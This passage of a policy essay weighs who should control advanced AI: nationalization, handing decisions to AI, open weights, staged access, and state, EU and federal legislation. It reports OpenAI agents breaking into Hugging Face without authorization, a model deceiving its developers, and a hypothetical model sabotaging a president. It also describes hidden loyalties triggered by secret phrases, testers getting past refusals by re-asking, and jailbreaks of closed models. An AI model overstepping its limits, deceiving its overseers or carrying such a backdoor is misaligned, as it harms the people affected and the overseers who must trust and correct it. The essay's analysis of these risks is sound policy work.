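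A single project is therefore safer from foreign spies and perhaps from accidents, but easier for the people who run it to abuse. The risk of abuse should count for more, because a government can improve the companies' security at any time but would struggle to bring back rival projects it had abolished.

### Arguments over nationalization

The case for public ownership of AI companies starts with distrust of their current owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not hold. He reads the casualty threshold in Anthropic's draft bill as permission for a model to kill up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because the threshold concerned when the government could block a model and did not make smaller harms legal. But he is right that the public cannot vote out the owners. Public ownership would also give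 taxpayers the profits.

Nationalizing AI companies would also make governments responsible for the companies' lawsuits. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who heads the software company Palantir, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of welcoming government involvement to shift their legal liabilities, for example over copyright. Neither Anthropic's Dario Amodei nor OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked for nationalization. Karp has an interest too, since Palantir sells software to governments and he favors a partnership between the state and companies like his. Buying the companies would also be expensive, because the US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes property, and OpenAI alone was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

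Adam Thierer writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or state ownership. This history does not show that the current call is wrong, because earlier technologies could not act on their own.

A better objection is that ownership does not settle who gives the orders. The same administration that would have taken over Anthropic punished it for refusing two military uses of Claude. Under public ownership, there would have been no private company to refuse. An international project would partly answer this objection, because no single president would command it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that major governments could set up such a project for existing developers to join, or that developers could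 agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. It also proposed an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Handing decisions to the AI

A third candidate for control is the AI itself. In November 2026 the heads of the leading companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions over to it. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. The week before, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* presents Wang's post as a reaction to that announcement. Earlier that month, Altman had called losing all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch".

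Three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An old company slide described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Mills, Amodei said in February that people should want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. He also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions than AI would.

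Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will "absurd". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his argument that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", since efficiency does not justify giving up self-government. He also opposed any AI company trying to usurp power, including on behalf of an AI. Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by the report it had published.

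His main defense was that people confuse governing with completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The distinction works well for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination and anyone can count the crashes. It is harder to apply to public decisions, where AI could end up governing through a series of steps that each look like a task. For example, an agency might let AI decide one disability claim, then all of them, and finally the eligibility rules, because no official has read as many files.

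Competition could push companies the same way. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than people can. Managers who insist on approving everything slow the company down, so they stop doing it. If this happens across the economy, people lose control without a coup. Ball says many in the industry think this is inevitable, but he rejects that view. His best evidence, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), is that people who hold it would have predicted far more unemployment by now. That suggests the change is slower than they expected, but not that it will stop.

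Resisting a handover may require extensive control over people. Ball admitted that if autonomous companies outcompete human ones, a free society might have to give up many of its principles. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of the same lecture, concludes that his remedies could lead to a government-run monopoly.

Anthropic's rivals had their own reasons to press the point. Anthropic had just made its record stock market debut, and Mills reports that some leaders feared talk of a handover would feed the public backlash against AI. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. His criticism is fair, but Anthropic's own position is no clearer. In November, the company said it did not expect that Claude could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human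 supervision. Yet Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and Amodei did not say where the limit should be, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out.

No company has published a convincing alternative. thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* describes a proposal from Boaz Barak of OpenAI to use trusted AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of the dangerous ones. The proposal would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. thezvi concludes that the only reliable way to avoid a handover is not to build superintelligence. Apollo Research more modestly asks companies to tell the government how much of their AI research they have automated.

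### Training models to refuse

If AI replaces the people who could refuse an illegal order, developers could train it to refuse such orders too. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules that forbid AI from helping with a coup, whoever asks. The constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude already prohibits it from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) makes a libertarian case for the same approach, arguing that developers should build restraint into the technology because citizens cannot trust a government to restrain itself.

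Such a rule must not let a model do more than refuse. A model that sabotaged a president it considered illegitimate would be seizing some power itself, and it might be wrong about the facts. Even refusing takes judgment, because after a disputed election both sides claim to be the lawful government, and a model asked to plan troop movements may see only one side's documents. A coup planner could also divide the work into requests that each look innocent.

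The people best placed to misuse a model can also remove its refusals. OpenAI reduced refusals for the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep versions with reduced refusals, but an executive planning a coup would use one of them while the public continued to use the version that refuses harmful requests.

A hidden loyalty is even harder to find. Suppose a secret phrase of six words, drawn from a list of 2,000, activates it. A tester who tried a million phrases every second would need about two million years to try all 64 billion billion. Examiners would do better to check the training data and the records of who changed it, though an insider could falsify these. They would also need to confirm that the model in use is the one they examined. They could do this by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights, but a match would not rule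 out a hidden loyalty.

The examiners who check whether an AI model is loyal to a particular person or group should answer to different authorities, so that no single person can appoint or dismiss them all. A company cannot credibly certify that its model is not loyal to its chief executive, and a government may want a model that is loyal to it, especially in classified systems that outsiders cannot see.

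### Why it might never happen

Skeptics think a state would stop an ambitious company long before it could take over. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argued in 2025 that officials already had enough legal power and would use it once they saw AGI as a matter of national security. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models offline within hours. A government can also seize data centers and arrest executives. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to end up governing the world. These are good reasons to worry less about companies acting alone, but not about a head of state, since the same government powers would help a president who wanted the models for himself.

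While several developers have models of similar strength, an aspiring dictator would have to control or outdo all of them, and one refusal could expose the plan. Merging the developers into one project would remove that obstacle, and so would one developer gaining a lead that kept growing.

Courts may be too slow to stop a coup, which could be over in days. Anthropic needed six months to win a final judgment against the Pentagon. But judges can still help by giving officials and soldiers a clear reason to disobey, if people are still needed to carry out the orders.

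The army is the strongest of these checks today because no country can yet fight without large numbers of people. This check weakens with every unit that AI takes over. Amodei warns about drone armies that obey unlawful orders, but according to Mills, he also said in February that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first. If both sides reason that way, democracies could give up the soldiers who might refuse an illegal order, even if nobody plans a coup.

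## Spreading access instead of choosing a controller

Some researchers reject the choice between companies and governments because either would have too much power if it controlled advanced AI. They would rather give many people access to capable AI, mainly by publishing model weights. A would-be dictator has a harder task if many other people have models as strong as his.

### The case for many hands

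Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, made this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), published in July 2023, when licensing was a leading proposal for controlling AI. He began with the difference between a model and a service built on it. A ChatGPT customer can only send the model messages, while someone with the weights can retrain it and remove its limits. A law that limits the public to the service therefore leaves the full model to the company's staff and to anyone who steals it. People seeking power would have even more reason to try to control the licensing board, because it would decide who could build the technology at all.

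Spreading access to advanced AI would let rival groups check one another. If one group used its model to hack or manipulate people, some of the others with comparable models would notice. More researchers would look for faults in the models and publish what they found. A lobbyist or a president would gain little by capturing an office that controlled one model among hundreds.

Two essays from July 2026 update the argument. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski focuses on finding faults. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, a data company with customers who run open models. He describes safety as "error correction" and says medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge mistakes. That is true of aviation, but aviation regulators can also ground airplanes, so aviation's record supports open investigation better than it supports letting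 anyone build and fly airplanes.

Konwinski's example of misplaced control is a policy that let Anthropic silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects mainly that the company thought the decision was its to make. He does not want openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders would give independent scientists enough computing power to work at the frontier. He admits that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies.

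Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, opposes giving sole control to a government, a company or the AI itself. "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," he writes in *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on his blog Windows on Theory. His model is the American system of checks and balances, and he doubts that a centralized project would ever hand its power back. He also recalls the hobbyists of the 1970s who helped replace IBM's giant machines with personal computers.

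Barak concedes that AI is moving the other way, because better models need more computing power. Open weights therefore spread the ability to use a model far more evenly than they spread power. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but running them takes chips. A company with 100,000 chips can run about 10,000 times as many copies as a laboratory with ten, even if both have the same weights.

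The companies' positions on open weights mostly match their business interests. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to publish weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models. Anthropic has never released open weights and declined to endorse them in July. Free models compete with the ones it sells. Altman warned in August against leaving AI to a handful of companies or people, but OpenAI keeps its most capable models closed, so in practice he is offering many people access to a model that his company controls.

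### Why one bad holder can be enough

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. By March 2026 people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). Those versions would remain even if Alibaba found a dangerous flaw and deleted the originals.

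Safeguards inside an open model offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Researchers at Far.ai did find hundreds of general-purpose jailbreaks for closed models from xAI and Google, but the owner of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

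The chance that someone attempts a serious misuse rises with the number of holders. If each holder independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting one in a given year, the chance that none of *n* holders tries is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The figures in the right-hand column assume that defenders stop 98% of attempts.

| Holders | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success |
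|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 18% |

Wider access to a model can make a successful attack less likely if it also helps defenders, though critics of open weights usually focus on the larger number of potential attackers. Suppose each organization with the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting an attack. If only 100 organizations have it, their potential victims do not, and half of all attempts succeed, the chance of a successful attack is about 5%. If 1,000 organizations have it, including the potential victims, and they stop 98% of attempts, the chance falls to about 2%.

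At 10,000 holders, though, the chance rises to 18%. Each time the number of holders grows tenfold, defenders have to cut the success rate to about a tenth to keep the risk the same, and nobody can cap the number of holders once the weights are public. The calculation also leaves out differences in severity. A ruler with the only copy might be impossible to remove, even though a criminal with one copy among thousands may do limited damage.

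### Attackers and defenders in 2026

The lag between open and closed models determines how soon an ability reaches everyone. AISI found that the best open models it tested were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results overstate what either kind of model could do against an alert company.

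Other measurements suggest that the gap is not closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October, for the newer GLM-5.3, and the lag in general ability at four months in May. Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even an eight-month lag is short for a hospital that keeps its computers for several years.

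Open models are also cheap to run. One long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, and needs only one victim with weak security.

Criminals also have access to AI. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combine hacking software, originally written to help organizations test their defenses, with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. In 2025 the NCSC had forecast that most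 criminal groups would adapt commercial and open models in this way.

The warning supports both sides. The resellers show that keeping weights private does not keep a model from criminals, so open weights are only part of the problem. The attackers used no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. The AI tools are also easy to detect, at least for now. But preventable attacks still harm victims who fail to prevent them, and cheap models let attackers search for such victims all day.

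Defenders cannot use the same models as freely as attackers. The NCSC's David Chismon says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that the obstacle is usually organizational rather than technical. An attacker does not care if an AI agent breaks something, but a hospital has to be sure that an agent told to isolate suspicious computers will not disconnect one that a surgeon is using. Chismon therefore expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defense struggles to keep up.

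The best counterexample is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Delangue also benefits if people trust open models, because his company hosts them. Its staff know far more about AI than most victims do, so the case shows only that open models can help a capable defender.

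### American companies and Chinese weights

Many American companies already depend on open models from China. Airbnb built a customer service agent on Qwen, which its chief executive called "fast and cheap", according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, and DoorDash uses several Chinese models. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the practice. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* says the chairs found that companies chose these models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and because no American open model could compete.

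The two chairs accept part of the case for spreading access. Their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), acknowledges that open models give companies an alternative to a few proprietary suppliers. If Anthropic raises its prices or cuts off a customer, the customer can switch to an open model. Their November report recommends a national program to support American open models with public computing power. It also recommends barring Chinese models from federal systems and, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

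But many people can hold copies of models that come from only a few sources. A few Chinese companies pay to train these models and could stop publishing them, perhaps on Beijing's orders. Users would keep their copies, but those would fall behind within months. Versions that people build from one model can also share its faults, so a hidden loyalty trained into the original might survive in thousands of products. Konwinski's commons would help because it would fund new models from people who answer to neither a frontier developer nor the Chinese state.

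China's release of open model weights also limits what the US government can achieve alone. If Congress banned the release of American weights, criminals could still download GLM-5.3, and American companies would have even fewer alternatives to it. The White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly does not cover open models, so they receive the least official scrutiny even though nobody can recall them after release.

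### Which abilities suit wide access

Wide access works best when each misuse does limited harm and victims can recover. Translation, teaching, customer service and most programming fit this description. Some people will use a translation model for fraud, but police and banks can deal with that case by case, and everyone else gets a useful tool that no company can take away.

Finding software flaws is a harder case because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. A flaw disappears once the software's developer fixes it and users install the fix, so defenders can win over time. Until then, everyone who gains the ability is a possible attacker. Wide access is therefore safer after the most important systems have been repaired.

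Open access is least suited to AI that can help make biological weapons, because a vaccine, unlike a software patch, takes months to develop, test and distribute. Howard proposes guarding the equipment instead of the model, for example by securing machines that print DNA. This is worth doing whatever happens to open weights, and it interferes with far fewer people than policing every computer. But it has the same weakness as open weights, since one careless supplier anywhere could be enough to enable an attack.

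Howard also argued that the law should regulate only the use of models, not their development, because a model cannot harm anyone until somebody uses it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Testing is a kind of use, so the break-in does not strictly contradict his argument, but rules written for customers and products would not have covered it.

Wide access to AI helps most against a power grab when the danger is one group's exclusive access to AI advice, hacking or persuasion. Opponents with a comparable model could expose a plot or protect their own computers. They would still have no defense against an army of drones, because downloading a model does not provide factories or weapons.

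### Defenders first

Staged access is a compromise that gives a new ability to defenders first and to everyone else later. Anthropic tried it in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected software companies before any public release. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reports that Mozilla used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had found 22 in version 148. The counts aren't directly comparable because the Firefox versions differ, but they make it hard to believe that Anthropic withheld the model only for publicity.

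Defenders have until open models catch up with Mythos Preview. If that takes four to seven months, it would happen between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its measurements do not show whether open models can repeat such a large jump, so defenders may have longer, but they cannot count on it. No American company or agency can give them more time if a Chinese developer decides to publish such a model.

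Defenders also have to get fixes to users quickly, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could read Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Staged access therefore needs fast, automatic updates as well as early warning, and it does least for organizations that take months to install updates.

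Somebody must also decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic chose the first companies, and by the summer the government was approving customers for new models. A volunteer who maintains a small free program used by thousands of banks may need access more than any one bank does, but is less likely to know whom to ask. Published criteria would help, and so would a fixed end date for each stage, so that anyone who wanted to extend a stage would have to give reasons.

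A fixed date makes sense for software, where repairs eventually reach most users, but much less sense for biological weapons, where no comparable repair exists. In that case, "defenders first" could mean defenders only for many years, and the people who decided who qualified as a defender would hold the kind of power that Howard wanted nobody to have.

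## Laws that divide control between companies, evaluators and government

A statute can both create and limit power over frontier models. How much discretionary power it creates depends on who decides, what standard they must apply, who pays the evaluator, who can overrule the decision and when the power expires. The American state laws passed so far leave almost every decision to the companies. The most ambitious bill in Congress would give many of those decisions to one cabinet secretary.

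### State laws and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

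SB 53 does not let California block a model, send in a tester or tell a company what its framework should require. A company can change a limit in its framework that it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a reason within 30 days. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote its second, weaker framework to comply with SB 53, and suspects a determined company could easily game any required risk report.

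The law also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that California did not require it to report the break-in.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. Its duties resemble California's, but companies have only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before the law was final, so New York cannot stop a release either.

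Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. The auditors will check whether a company followed the rules, but a model can be dangerous even if the company followed them. The audits in the White House Accord have the same weakness, though a company cannot simply withdraw from a state law.

The European Union's AI Act goes much further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also classify models trained with fewer operations this way. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, appoint its own experts to examine the model, and tell the company to withdraw it from the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with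 revenue of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million in California.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026, and models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply. National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's largest gap is that it mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, the stage at which OpenAI's agents caused damage.

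| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a model is safe enough | The company | The company | The company | The company, then the Commission |
| Standard | The company's own framework | The company's own framework | Compliance with the rules | Whether the company has assessed and reduced systemic risks |
| Who pays the evaluator | No outside evaluator | No outside evaluator | Normally the company | The Commission, for experts it appoints |
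| Who can overrule a penalty | State courts | State courts | State courts | EU courts |

None of these laws has an expiry date. That matters little for the state laws, which mainly require disclosure, but more for the EU's law, because the Commission can also change its computing threshold. The Commission holds that power for five years at a time, with automatic renewal unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

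### One model under Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing with the power to block a model, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor, and capability thresholds. The law would apply only to frontier developers. Suppose such a law is in force, and a company wants to train a model called Heron.

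The company begins on 1 March with a risk assessment. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the assessment must cover alignment, monitoring and security, and that the company must do another before using the model internally. Regulators could therefore learn of a problem months before release. They could also block the training run, but they would have little evidence then, because nobody can reliably predict everything an untrained model will be able to do.

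Capability thresholds should make that decision less arbitrary. For example, if a model can break into well-defended networks, the rules might require the company to have security strong enough to keep foreign spies from stealing it. A company whose security is too weak can improve it and carry on. Amodei also considered a cap on computing power but prefers thresholds because they give companies a direct reason to make models safer, according to Prime's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). But he proposes no values for the thresholds and would leave those to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, a federal AI testing center, so whoever ran the agency would hold much of the power.

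Embedded evaluators work continuously inside the company. Amodei's model is bank supervision, in which government examiners work full-time inside the largest US banks. The main regulator of national banks funds its examiners through mandatory fees on the banks, so a bank cannot stop paying an examiner it dislikes. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose which evaluators to admit. thezvi reports that both companies give evaluators less access than an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

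Giving examiners access also does little good if nobody acts on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve later admitted that its supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to fix its problems. AI evaluators therefore need an official who has a duty to respond when they find something serious.

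Heron finishes training on 1 July. Government testers, or private ones with a government license, check it for the risks listed in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026): biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and "other national-security risks". They find that it gives real help with biological weapons, so the agency blocks its release. The company adds safeguards, the testers approve them, and Heron goes on sale on 15 September.

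In June, Amodei wanted to limit the power to block a model to four named risks, with protection against political favoritism. The November list is open-ended because it includes "other national-security risks," and national security was the government's stated reason for taking his own company's models offline. He still wants officials to follow a defined administrative process.

Meanwhile, the company cannot use Heron to help build its next frontier model for 60 to 90 days, although it can use Heron for safety work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own 14-day trial starts when training ends. If the legal wait is 90 days and starts at the same point, it ends on 29 September. Customers would therefore get Heron two weeks before its developer could use it to build a successor. The law would need to specify whether a rival developer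 that buys access to Heron also has to wait.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A simple calculation shows why. If each model has to help build the next one, a company can complete this many generations a year:

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
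|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 21 days | 17.4 | 10.4 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The wait holds a company back only slightly when progress is slow, but much more once AI speeds progress up. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. In practice, companies could go faster, because they could keep using older models that had finished their wait. The rule also applies only to models much more capable than earlier ones, so a company might divide one large advance into several small ones.

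Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short. He says in Common Dreams that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table supports him, since a company that now builds two generations a year could still double its pace under a 60-day wait. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) raises the earlier problem of how to define self-improvement. If an AI agent runs experiments and a person approves the results, it is unclear whether the model has helped build its successor.

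In a broader criticism, also reported by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists cannot yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could make companies look safe while they carry on as before. This is a serious objection to treating a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one to testing itself, because a test that finds a danger still gives officials a reason to act.

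Other critics worry about who would run the system. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A partisan column in Hot Air argues that the likely evaluators have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It exaggerates how much Anthropic controls them, but the field is small, so a law should make evaluators disclose their funding and bar them from evaluating companies they have ties to.

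Charlie Bullock, who had been fairly mild about Anthropic's leaked draft bill, liked the essay but does not expect the company to act on it. He proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to support it publicly. That would be a fair test of whether the company will act, because the leaked draft made it extremely hard for the government to block a model, according to Nathan Calvin, whose criticism thezvi relays.

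### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, which amounts to licensing.

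The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the main terms of the House bill. A system generally counts as "advanced" if it was trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the secretary of the new department would adjust that figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not already released. Read literally, these terms would stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a security flaw.

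The secretary would have a great deal of discretion, and could raise the threshold to exempt a favored company or lower it to catch a critic's smaller models. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed, so a president could prolong it by leaving positions empty, or end it by quickly filling them with people who would approve anything.

The definition of superintelligence matters even more, because that ban is permanent. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some current models arguably qualify. The House bill is narrower, covering AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. But it would also restrict systems that could help create such AI, which might include any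 good programming model.

The department would monitor models throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Inspectors would almost certainly need to enter data centers and company networks to do this. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in, but it has been more willing to allow warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers. If courts treated AI companies as closely regulated, inspectors could enter far more freely.

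People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some offenders could also be banned from the industry for 10 years. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. Such heavy penalties would deter companies but also give officials leverage, because a company that risked dissolution would probably do what the secretary asked without waiting for an order it could challenge.

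Sanders and Casar argue that developers have already lost control of their models, citing the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They also say that companies promised to pause if AI became too dangerous but then kept racing. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints a statement in which Sanders compared AI development to a car speeding towards a cliff, whose driver has to brake, not just slow down. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Their support deserves some weight because they could lose their jobs if the bill passes.

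Critics raise four main objections:

- **Lost benefits.** Daniel Castro, who heads a technology think tank, says in ITIF (2026) that better AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. Technology companies help fund his organization.
- **Foreign competition.** The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), calls a permanent ban by one country too broad, though he finds parts of the bill defensible. The bill would make the United States seek international agreements, but the American pause would not wait for them.
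- **Existing models.** Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. OpenAI's agents have certainly carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. The sponsors would reply that this is why they wrote the bill.
- **Political abuse.** Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers are serious but warns that a cabinet agency could become politicized. The events of June make this the most convincing objection, because the president would appoint the secretary.

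An older bipartisan bill would require testing without giving one official so much discretion. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Developers would have to take part and hand over information before deployment, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a year of fines would total $365 million, less than half a percent of what Anthropic raised when it went public. The text on Congress.wiki ties deployment to cooperation, so a developer that cooperated could apparently release a model even if it did badly in testing. The department would then propose stronger controls to Congress.

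| | Amodei's principles | H.R. 10538 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal agency | The secretary of the new department | The Energy Department tests, and Congress decides on further controls |
| Standard | Unacceptable risk, plus thresholds the agency sets | A computing threshold for the pause and a comparison with humans for the ban | Cooperation with the tests |
| Who pays for testing | Taxpayers or companies, depending on who tests | Mainly taxpayers | Mainly taxpayers |
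| Appeal | A defined administrative process | An ordinary lawsuit against the department | An ordinary lawsuit against the department |
| What expires | The waiting period, unless the agency extends it | The pause, once the department is ready | The whole program after seven years, unless Congress renews it |

Under S. 2938, the department could propose a new definition of "advanced", but Congress would have to approve it, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* says the testing program would have to start within 90 days. These terms limit officials well, but they leave the public less protected if the tests find a serious danger and Congress does not act.

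### The light-touch alternative

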